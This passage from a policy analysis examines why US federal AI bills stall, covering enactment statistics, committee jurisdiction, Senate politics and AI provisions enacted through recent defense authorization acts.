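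The 6.25% figure for all bills is too high to be an enactment rate for this period. By the Brookings counts, no Congress since 1999–2000 has enacted that large a share of its bills. Adding bills that Congress voted down would not raise the share to 6.25%, because leaders and committee chairs rarely schedule votes they expect to lose. The figure matches the share of House bills that passed the House in the 118th Congress, 660 out of 10,556. This may be a coincidence, but if the figure came from there, the poster compares final outcomes for AI bills with passage through a single chamber for other bills.

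A better comparison is between the enactment rates for AI bills, 2.0% (3 of 150), and for all bills, 2.5%. At the 2.5% rate, 150 bills would produce between three and four laws on average, and three or fewer about 48% of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference in either direction, since three laws from 150 bills is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%.

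AI bills appear to get out of committee about as often as other bills, so the 59.3% does not show that committees treat them unusually harshly either. In the dataset, 17 of the 150 bills, or 11%, reached a floor calendar or a final outcome. In the 118th Congress, committees reported about 8.5% of the bills introduced in their own chamber. The two measures are similar but not identical.

These results depend on which bills the dataset includes, and it cannot include all of them. Stanford's AI Index counted 88 AI-related federal bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025). That is 269 in two years, compared with 150 on the poster for more than eight years. The AI Index may use a broader definition, but if nearly all the missing bills failed, the true passage rate for AI bills could be well below average. A separate count for the current Congress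 suggests that AI bills pass at about the average rate. By February 2026, members had introduced 145 AI bills and one had passed, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. That rate, 0.7%, matches LegiScan's figure for all measures nine months later.

### Why three laws cannot explain success

Khan and colleagues also looked for features of bills that predict stalling. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome. The 12 features were eight subject categories, the chamber where the bill began, the sponsor's party, the number of sponsors, and whether the sponsors were bipartisan. They trained the model on 80% of the bills and tested it on the rest, and resampled the data 100 times to estimate uncertainty. A ridge penalty pulled the coefficients toward zero to prevent extreme estimates.

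Three successes are far too few for a model like this. If half of all AI bills began in the Senate, all three laws would come from there by chance one time in eight, and starting in the Senate would look like a cause of success. With 12 features, three bills will nearly always have something in common. About half of all random 80/20 splits would also leave no enacted bill in the test group, so there would be no success to test the predictions against. A ridge penalty makes the estimates more stable but adds no information. By contrast, *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) used all House and Senate bills from 1993 to 2014, which by the Brookings counts is roughly 100,000 bills and more than 4,000 laws.

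The poster's main statistical finding is that bills with more sponsors are more likely to stall. The coefficient is 0.81, so each additional unit of the sponsor variable multiplies the odds of stalling by about 2.2. The poster does not define the unit. If it were a single sponsor, five more sponsors would multiply the odds by more than 50, so Khan and colleagues probably rescaled the variable.

The finding has a p-value of 0.027, meaning that a result at least this strong would turn up 2.7% of the time if the number of sponsors made no difference. But the model tests 12 features, and if none of them mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 28% of the time. Khan and colleagues say they used a Bonferroni correction, which accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is about 0.004,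 and 0.027 is above it. The published p-values could already include the correction, which would multiply each by 12, but this is unlikely. None of them is above 0.83, so all 12 original p-values would have to be below 0.07.

The definition of stalling is also unclear. The poster separates bills that stalled in committee from bills that had no action after introduction. If the model predicts only the first outcome, a bill that attracted 20 sponsors and a hearing before it stopped would count as stalled, while a bill that got no action would not. Having more sponsors would then predict stalling partly because bills with more sponsors got further.

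Even a solid correlation would not show that recruiting cosponsors hurts a bill. Cosponsors can join while a bill waits, so slow bills have more time to collect them. Ambitious bills may also attract both more supporters and more opponents. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 law on intimate images, had 21 cosponsors, according to Legisletter. One law does not disprove a tendency, but it does show that a bill with many cosponsors can pass.

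Khan and three co-authors have since analyzed a much larger sample, 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*. They model the floor vote and enactment as separate stages. Bipartisan support was the decisive factor at enactment, which is evidence against the idea that broad coalitions slow bills down. They also found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. This gap probably has more to do with Congress than with AI, because state legislatures generally enact a much larger share of their bills on any subject.

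### Bills that become law inside other bills

All the rates so far count a bill as a success only if it becomes law under its own number. GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation, counted 34 enactments in 2023. Howerter (2024), in *2023 legislative record and key events for the 118th Congress*, notes that this figure excludes bills enacted as part of other legislation. Political scientists call these bills hitchhikers.

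*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson 2020) measured how common hitchhikers were over two decades of lawmaking. Software similar to a plagiarism detector compared the wording of failed bills with that of laws from the same Congress to find bills that had been inserted whole into a law.

LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports that about half of all bills that became law did so as "hitchhikers", meaning they were enacted as part of another bill. By its figures, a Congress usually produces about 300 laws from 10,000 bills, so counting hitchhikers raises the success rate from about 3% to about 6% and doubles the number of members with at least one success. Sponsors of hitchhikers are much more likely to belong to the minority party or to hold no leadership post. Senate bills became law more often as part of a House bill than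 on their own.

The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted only complete bills absorbed within the same Congress. They missed bills that lost a few sections on the way and bills that were absorbed after being reintroduced in a later Congress. Text matching also misses ideas rewritten in new words.

A bill's own record can be misleading, because its language may become law through another bill. In the 1960s, Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a car safety bill with 12 cosponsors, but it made no progress in committee. The committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, then introduced his own bill with much of the same language and got it enacted in 1966. In a dataset like the one on the poster, Ribicoff's bill would appear as another case of many sponsors and no progress.

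Packaging bills into larger laws has probably become more important since then. In 1987–1988, Congress enacted 713 public laws totaling 4,839 pages. In 2021–2022, it enacted about half as many, 362, but they ran to 8,742 pages. The political scientist James Curry told PolitiFact that some laws combine dozens of proposals that were once separate bills. Ordinary members can still contribute to these laws. Using interviews and text analysis, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) found that members of both parties get non-spending provisions into large appropriations acts.

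### The same eight bills, counted twice

The table in the previous section lists eight bills from the 116th, 117th and 118th Congresses, which have ended, so the results are final. None of the eight became law as a standalone bill, but the text of two, the National AI Initiative Act and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, became law as part of defense acts.

| Counting method | AI bills enacted | Rate for all bills |
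|---|---|---|
| By title | 0 of 8 | About 2.5% |
| By text | 2 of 8 (25%) | About 5%, if half of enacted bills are still hitchhikers |

The 25% is not a fair estimate for AI bills in general, because all eight bills are prominent, and two of them are prominent partly because they became law. A complete list would include many obscure bills that failed by either method of counting. Including the current Congress would add at least one success when counting by text, a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks).

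A dataset that follows each bill's own status would record both successes as stalled. A researcher who searched for laws that mention AI would find the two defense acts, but might count hundreds of pages on ships and military pay as AI legislation. Avoiding both errors requires tracing the text of each bill.

Whether bills are tracked by title or by text matters less for those that bind companies. Only two of the eight would have put duties on AI developers or deployers: the Thune-Klobuchar bill on high-risk uses and the Romney bill on frontier models. Both failed by either measure.

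## Does committee jurisdiction explain the stalls?

Committees explain some of the stalls, probably because their leaders can stop a bill they dislike, sometimes even after the committee has approved it. The most common argument, that AI cuts across so many committees that bills get lost among them, is probably wrong. The Thune-Klobuchar, Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills would all bind developers, and each went only to the Senate Commerce Committee.

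### Which committees handle AI

Each chamber's rules list the subjects each committee covers. Neither list has a separate entry for AI, so an AI bill goes to whichever committee handles the activity or agency it deals with.

| Committee | Relevant subjects | Examples of AI bills or provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Interstate commerce, science and technology policy, technical standards | Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill; Romney bill |
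| Senate Judiciary | Courts, criminal law, antitrust, civil liberties | Lawsuits against developers; criminal penalties |
| Senate Homeland Security | Homeland security, organization of the federal government | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act |
| Senate Energy | Energy research, civilian nuclear energy | Research programs at the national laboratories |
| Senate Armed Services | The military, nuclear weapons | Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act |
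| House Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, public health | FRONTIER Act (primary committee) |
| House Science | NIST, civilian research | National AI Initiative Act; FRONTIER Act (second committee) |
| House Judiciary | Courts, criminal law, antitrust, civil liberties | Lawsuits against developers; antitrust exemptions |
| House Armed Services | The military, nuclear weapons | Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act |

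Other committees also have some claim to jurisdiction over AI. Between March and early July 2023, Congress held at least 10 AI hearings in eight committees or subcommittees, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023), which argues for a committee dedicated to technology. The AI task force that the House formed in February 2024 had members from five committees, including Intelligence and Oversight (The Washington Times, 2024). A legal briefing on Mondaq (2023) predicted that the number of committees would slow AI legislation even if the Senate majority leader made it a priority.

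Small changes in wording can change a referral, especially in the House, where a bill goes to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. CAISI is part of NIST, which falls under the Science Committee, so a bill that only told CAISI to offer voluntary tests would probably go there alone. If the bill also required companies to submit their models, it would go to Energy and Commerce as well. In March 2026, the House referred the GUARDRAILS Act, an AI bill, to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committee, while the Senate referred its version to the Commerce Committee alone, according to Legisletter.

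The agency named in a bill does not determine which committee receives it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department, but the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee rather than the Energy Committee. This is probably because the bill mainly affects companies, which could not deploy an advanced system "in interstate or foreign commerce" without taking part in the program.

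In June 2026, Legisletter listed only one of Commerce's 28 members as a cosponsor of the bill. Hawley sits on the Judiciary, Homeland Security and Small Business committees but not on Commerce, so he cannot offer the text as an amendment when Commerce marks up another AI bill. Sponsors can steer a bill toward a more favorable committee only by changing what the bill does. A bill that let people sue developers, for example, might have gone to Judiciary, where Hawley has a vote, but it would have been a different policy.

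### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) stalled even though only one Senate committee had jurisdiction over it, which suggests that divided jurisdiction is not the main obstacle. The bill would have given a statutory basis to the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which a later president could abolish because President Biden had created it by executive order. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, sponsored the bill. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on Armed Services, among the cosponsors.

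The bill also required little of companies. The institute would develop standards and voluntary guidelines, and set up model-testing facilities with the national laboratories. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

Even so, the bill was slow to get through committee. Cantwell introduced it in April 2024, and the committee pulled it from a markup scheduled for May, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The committee marked it up on July 31.

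Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, led the opposition. In an opening statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical." He argued that big AI companies were exaggerating the dangers to get rules that would protect them from competitors. He wanted Congress to pass only "incremental and targeted" AI bills. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he also objected that the bill would put "a radical AI Safety Institute" into law.

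One of Cruz's several amendments would have replaced the entire bill with a 10-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar, but no other senator supported it, according to Axios (2024). Another, which passed by voice vote, would have had the president prohibit federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way," among other things. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, wrote that this amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill and gut Biden's order, IT Brew (2024) reported. A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats said Cantwell had accepted it to avoid delay and would have many opportunities to fix the bill later.

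The committee then approved the bill by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cantwell had moved it past the stage where most bills stop, but it now contained text that her own side wanted to remove, and Cruz still opposed it.

Cantwell did not formally report the bill until December 18, 20 weeks after the vote and 16 days before the Congress ended, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). It became number 725 on the calendar and never got a floor vote. The delay was probably not decisive, because even if Cantwell had reported the bill earlier, Cruz could have objected to unanimous consent and forced Schumer to spend days on cloture.

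That left must-pass bills as the remaining route. In October, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and others urged Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican cosponsor of the House version, was "highly confident" that at least part of it would advance. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, was less hopeful and noted that the bill provided no money. The institute was then running on a $10 million grant.

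Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson were working on a deal to attach an AI package to must-pass legislation. The deal fell through, Axios reported in early December, when negotiators released the defense bill. Axios reported that the stopgap spending bill later that month also left out the bills to regulate AI. Schumer said Senate Republicans walked away after winning the November elections.

Axios attributed the stall more specifically to a few Republican holdouts in the Senate, including Cruz, who had kept this bill and similar ones out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Todd Young, the lead Republican cosponsor, offered to rename or edit the bill to meet anyone's concerns, and said nobody had ever raised a substantive objection.

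Cruz's position on the committee probably made the objection more powerful. In September 2024, the leaders of the Armed Services Committee filed a package of 93 amendments to the Senate defense bill, all with support from both parties and from the committees with jurisdiction, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024). If negotiators normally expect that support, the senior Republican on Commerce can keep a Commerce bill out of such a package without winning a vote.

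The committee also approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images, at the July 31 markup, and that bill did become law. Cruz had introduced it with Amy Klobuchar. It failed to pass before that Congress ended, but Cruz became chair of Commerce in January 2025 and the new Congress enacted it by May. A ban on publishing intimate images is easier to vote for than a new federal office, so Cruz's support may not account for the whole difference. Still, Commerce was clearly able to handle AI bills. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was referred to Cruz's committee that September and was still there nine months later.

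### Schumer's forums and roadmap

The July 2024 markup came 19 months into a 24-month Congress. Some critics attribute the late start to Schumer, who chose to start the Senate's work on AI outside the committees. In a June 2023 speech, he said that AI moved too fast for committee hearings alone and announced "AI Insight Forums." He and Democrat Martin Heinrich formed a working group with Republicans Young and Mike Rounds to lead the effort.

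The group held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts that fall, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). In May 2024, the group published a "roadmap" of priorities for Senate committees, with a goal of $32 billion a year for non-defense AI work. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap did not propose specific legislation.

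Schumer left the bills with the committees. He had said from the start that they must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). After the roadmap came out, he met with the committee chairs and urged them to report AI bills, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. By the end of July, the Commerce and Homeland Security committees had both marked up some AI bills, according to Schumer in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*.

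The main drawback of the forums was the time they took. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called them a "stalling tactic" in a statement that Miller and Hendrix collected. They said the forums had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said the roadmap was "punting legislative action to Senate committees." Those committees had been free to act all along. Thune and Klobuchar, for instance, introduced their bill in November 2023, while the forums were going on. But committee chairs had some reason to wait for the majority leader's promised plan, and when it arrived, the Senate had only about seven months left in that Congress.

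*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the closed forums contributed to the failure of the AI bills, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. This seems overstated. Committees were holding AI hearings throughout 2023, and the Future of AI Innovation Act had broad support but a few senators blocked it. A fuller public record might have made it politically harder for them to object, but there is little sign that it would have changed Cruz's mind.

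### Eleven bills and no floor vote

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The count covers AI bills in general, although Saxena highlights a measure that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. In the week of September 17, the House passed a bill on how data centers affect energy costs, so its leaders had floor time for a related subject.

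If committees were the only barrier, some of these eleven bills should have been moving toward a vote by mid-September. But that was early to judge them, because Congress is usually away in August and many reported bills wait more than a few weeks. The count shows that House committees will approve AI bills, but not that House leaders had decided to block these eleven.

In the Senate, the Commerce Committee itself was holding back. Cruz, its chair, said in September that the committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup but questioned whether the parties could agree, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By then he was also working on a bill with Majority Leader Thune and Klobuchar. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, still saw no proposal ready for a vote.

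A bill can therefore go without a markup because it lacks the votes rather than because the chair is blocking it. Both have probably happened to AI bills in the Senate. Cruz openly fought the bill on the safety institute in 2024, but in 2026 he said that he wanted a deal.

### Proposals for a new committee

Several Democrats want to give AI its own committee. In September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders to create a bipartisan select committee, a panel set up for a particular subject, at the start of the next Congress. It could issue subpoenas and would have to recommend legislation (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Ben Ray Luján also called for a select committee that month, saying Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate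 Select Committee on AI*).

The idea became part of a leadership contest after Democrats won the Senate. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and to Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, to ask for their plans on AI. In the letter, he suggested a select committee that could "complement" the existing ones but did not specify which bills, if any, it would handle (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

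Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate, arguing that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. His plan would also give existing committees a stronger oversight role and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on technology until 1995. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also argues for a joint select committee, to address the danger of automated AI research.

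Schumer's response relied on the existing committees. A spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming Democratic chairs and other members on an AI agenda for January. The chairs have an obvious interest in that approach, because a new committee with power over AI bills would take a prominent subject from them just as they regain control of the agenda.

The most important design choice is whether the new committee could send bills to the floor. A committee that could only investigate and recommend might still be useful, since it could question company executives under oath and build the public record that Hickok and Rotenberg wanted. But its proposals would still need markup in Commerce, Judiciary or another standing committee. That would add a stage without removing any, and Schumer's forums showed that a preliminary stage can take up much of a two-year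 Congress.

From 1946 to 1977, Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that could report bills to both chambers. A similar committee for AI could spare a broad bill from separate reviews by Commerce, Judiciary and Homeland Security. It would help less with a narrow bill that already goes to one committee. Either bill would still need floor time, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

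The change of party control may matter more for the Senate bills than a new committee would. As the senior Democrat on Commerce, Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair in January. In a September floor speech quoted by Roll Call, she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. If she becomes chair and bills like Hawley and Blumenthal's get markups in 2027, that will be good evidence that the chair was the obstacle in committee, but it will not make the bills any easier to pass on the floor.

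## What gets into law through the annual defense bill?

Congress has passed most of its AI legislation through the annual defense bill since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. A handful deal with catastrophic risk, and these mostly direct government agencies to assess, plan or write guidance. No defense act has required a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it.

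A provision's chances of getting into the NDAA seem to depend partly on whether it puts duties on agencies or on companies, but more on whether it draws an objection from the White House or from a committee leader whose consent the negotiators want. Congress has used defense acts to regulate private firms several times, and negotiators have kept out an AI bill that put no duty on any company.

### How outside text gets into the bill

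The easiest route into the NDAA is through the Armed Services committees' own drafts, because opponents of a provision already in a draft have to find the votes to remove it.

Senators file hundreds of floor amendments to the NDAA, and most never get a vote. In 2026, for example, Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed an amendment on cooperation against AI security risks. The Congressional Record lists it as "ordered to lie on the table," which means the Senate has the text on file but has not taken it up. The senators wanted the defense bill to include an antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Judiciary Committee handles antitrust law, so its leaders probably had a say in the amendment too.

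An amendment has a better chance if it is included in the manager's amendment, a package that the leaders of the Armed Services Committee assemble and the Senate can adopt in one step. In July 2026, three bills on AI chips were included in that package, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks.

The chair and the senior minority member of each Armed Services committee lead the private talks on the bill's final text, and party leaders step in on the hardest disputes. The negotiators also seek consent from the leaders of other committees for provisions in those committees' jurisdiction.

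Export controls fall under the Senate Banking Committee, whose chair, Tim Scott, agreed on December 3, 2026, to let the three chip bills into the final text. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His refusal could have kept the bills out, even though they had been in the Senate package since July.

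Other members have little time to examine the negotiated text. The committees released the fiscal 2026 version on Sunday, December 7, 2025, and the House passed it three days later, according to O'Connor in the Taiwan Security Monitor.

This timetable has worked against the strictest AI bills. Romney introduced his bill a day after the Senate gave final approval to the fiscal 2025 act. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs ten days before the Senate passed its fiscal 2026 version, and Moran and Lieu introduced the kill switch bill the week the House passed its fiscal 2027 version. All three came too late for the committee drafts, so their absence from the NDAA is only weak evidence that negotiators would have refused them.

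### The enactments of 2021 to 2024

The National AI Initiative Act became Division E of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. President Trump vetoed the NDAA over unrelated matters, including the renaming of military bases, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. An AI research bill alone probably would not have won the two-thirds vote in both chambers needed to override a veto.

The act created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and gave NIST two years to write the voluntary risk framework. NIST published it in January 2023, roughly on time. The task was clearly defined, and NIST's staff already wrote technical standards.

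The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, in sections 7301 to 7309 of the fiscal 2023 NDAA, was further from its agencies' usual work. It required the Homeland Security Secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of dangers that could set back human civilization or cause extinction over the next 30 years. A report to Congress was due within a year, by December 2023. The act also called for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

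RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, published the assessment in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that AI could make some of the other dangers worse, and stressed how uncertain the risk from AI was.

The assessment gave Congress an official account of the problem, which was the main thing Portman and Peters had wanted, but it did not give any agency the power to reduce the risk. The law requires a new report only every ten years, which is reasonable for supervolcanoes but much too long for AI. RAND finished the assessment before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed, and the act does not require the government to revise the AI chapter before the 2030s.

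Under Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The Markey-Lieu bill of 2023 would have gone further by banning federal funds for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

A statement of policy is much easier to set aside than a funding ban, which legally limits what officials may do. This one changed little in practice because the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human involved in these decisions. The statement does put Congress on record, so a later administration would have to explain any change to the policy.

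### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

Congress went further in December 2025. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department is considering buying.

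This resembles the testing that Hawley and Blumenthal want, except that the government acts as a customer instead of a regulator. If a model does badly, the Pentagon can decline to use it, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds and left key terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

The deadlines are also long. The Pentagon had until June 1, 2026, to form the team, and the framework is due a year later. The Pentagon has until January 1, 2028, to finish assessing its major AI systems, and by then developers will have replaced most of the models it was using when the act passed.

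A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the definition leaves out systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. An experimental model that 40 people used to plan cyberattacks would not count as major, however dangerous it was.

Section 6601 directs the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile governments. The section belongs to the annual intelligence authorization act, which Congress included in the defense act. Romney's bill addressed similar threats but would have required developers to follow federal cybersecurity standards. NSA guidance may be more useful than a badly written rule, since the agency knows how foreign intelligence services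 operate, but a company that finds the advice expensive can disregard it.

Section 1513 comes closest to binding AI developers. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and other attacks. The Pentagon must then apply the framework to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it, through its procurement rules or similar means. A developer can avoid these duties by not selling to the Pentagon.

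The administration's priorities may weaken all of these provisions. According to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for military AI, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Kraus thinks the Pentagon may carry out the assessment framework with less emphasis on safety than the statute suggests. Section 1513 also leaves officials room to put less emphasis on safety, because it directs them to weigh the security benefits of new requirements against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

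### The AGI steering committee

Section 1535 of the defense act is the clearest case of Congress legislating on AI systems more capable than today's. It creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A standalone bill, S. 2604, also proposed a steering committee on AGI, but the idea became law through the defense act.

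| Clause | What section 1535 requires |
|---|---|
| Leadership | The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs |
| Meetings | At least one every three months |
| Policy | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and for reducing its risks |
| Forecast | An analysis of the models and technologies that could lead to AGI |
| Military effects | An analysis of what would happen if the Pentagon put advanced AI or AGI into its networks |
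| Human control | A strategy with ethical, policy and technical guardrails to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse |
| Adversaries | An assessment of rivals' progress toward AGI, the threats it poses and options to counter them |
| Report | A report to Congress by January 31, 2027 |
| End date | The committee closes on December 31, 2027 |

The list of topics is ambitious, covering the dangers that an adversary gets AGI and that the Pentagon loses control of its own systems. The co-chairs are senior enough to change how the department works if they take an interest.

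According to Kraus, an earlier version of the defense bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks, but the enacted section leaves the term undefined. This avoids a definition that could go out of date, but it also lets officials decide whether existing models are close enough to AGI to need attention now. A committee that wanted to avoid the issue could treat AGI as a distant prospect and focus its report on China.

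The section also provides no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy principals may hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies the statute and postpone the harder disagreements. They calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

The Pentagon was supposed to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, no public material showed whether the committee existed or had met. The department may still have met the deadline, because the act does not require it to announce the committee. In March, Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

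The committee could finish a report by January 31 even if it started late, since staff can draft one in a few months, but a late or thin report seems more likely. The committee doesn't have to produce anything in its last 11 months, so its influence after January will depend mostly on whether members of Congress keep asking about it. Democrats will lead the Armed Services committees by the time the report is due, and they may be more willing than Republicans to embarrass the Pentagon over a missed deadline.

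### The chip bill that fell out in 2025

The GAIN AI Act, which Banks sponsored, would have required makers of advanced AI chips to fill orders from US customers before exporting to China and other "countries of concern." Training frontier models requires such chips, so limits on them affect who can build these models. In September 2025, Roger Wicker, the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding the requirement to the Senate's fiscal 2026 defense bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). In October, the Senate passed its version of the bill with the requirement included.

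Parts of the industry backed GAIN AI. Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025) reports that Amazon and Microsoft, which buy many chips, liked the sponsors' changes to the bill. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed it. In November, administration officials called key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose the bill.

Negotiators left GAIN AI out of the final text. Lawfare attributes the decision to lobbying by both the White House and Nvidia, but their influence is hard to separate because Nvidia's chief executive had spent months persuading the administration. The attempt to add preemption of state AI laws failed in the same talks.

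GAIN AI's defeat also shows how a president can influence the NDAA without a veto. Congress overrode Trump's 2020 veto of the defense bill because members of both parties wanted the rest of the bill. In the closed talks of 2025, officials could oppose a single provision, and no member had to cast a recorded vote against limits on chip sales to China.

The Senate agreed by voice vote to add a second measure on China to its bill. This was the FIGHT China Act, which would restrict US investment in sensitive Chinese technology, according to *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill* (LaRoss, 2025). This time, the final defense act included a law on the same subject, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. It limits private outbound investment in fields that include AI and semiconductors, and it authorizes $150 million a year for two years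 to run the program.

The investment rules in COINS and the chip rule in GAIN AI both put duties on private companies and were aimed at China. The main difference was that COINS gave an existing program a firmer legal basis, while GAIN AI would have created a new obligation that the White House did not want. The Treasury Department was already restricting such investments under a 2023 order from President Biden, and the Trump administration had left the regulations in place.

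### Do duties on companies always fail?

The table compares the main AI provisions that Congress enacted, dropped or considered for recent defense acts.

| Provision | Defense bill | Who would have duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act | Fiscal 2021 | Civilian agencies | Enacted |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Fiscal 2023 | Homeland Security and FEMA | Enacted |
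| Human control of nuclear weapons | Fiscal 2025 | Nobody directly; a statement of policy | Enacted |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Fiscal 2025, proposed | Commerce Department | Left out |
| Model assessment (section 1533) | Fiscal 2026 | Pentagon | Enacted |
| AGI steering committee (section 1535) | Fiscal 2026 | Pentagon | Enacted |
| AI security guidance (section 6601) | Fiscal 2026 | NSA | Enacted |
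| Security rules for contractors (section 1513) | Fiscal 2026 | Pentagon and its AI suppliers | Enacted |
| COINS Act | Fiscal 2026 | Private investors | Enacted |
| GAIN AI Act | Fiscal 2026, proposed | Chipmakers | Dropped |

Most of the enacted provisions impose duties on agencies, though COINS, which also passed, binds private investors. Cruz and a few other Republican senators objected to the Future of AI Innovation Act, which kept it out of the defense bill even though its duties fell on a government office.

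The fiscal 2025 act makes this second exception more significant because it gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in statute. The failed bill would have done the same for the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. Both offices are concerned with the risks of advanced AI, but different committees oversee them. The NSA's center belongs to defense and intelligence, which the negotiators' own committees and their close allies oversee, while the safety institute falls under the Commerce Committee.

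Older defense acts also contain plenty of business regulation. The fiscal 2019 act included the Export Control Reform Act, which is the main legal basis for today's controls on chip sales. The fiscal 2021 act included the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to tell the government who owned them. Neither law is about AI, but both show that Congress can impose duties on companies through the NDAA.

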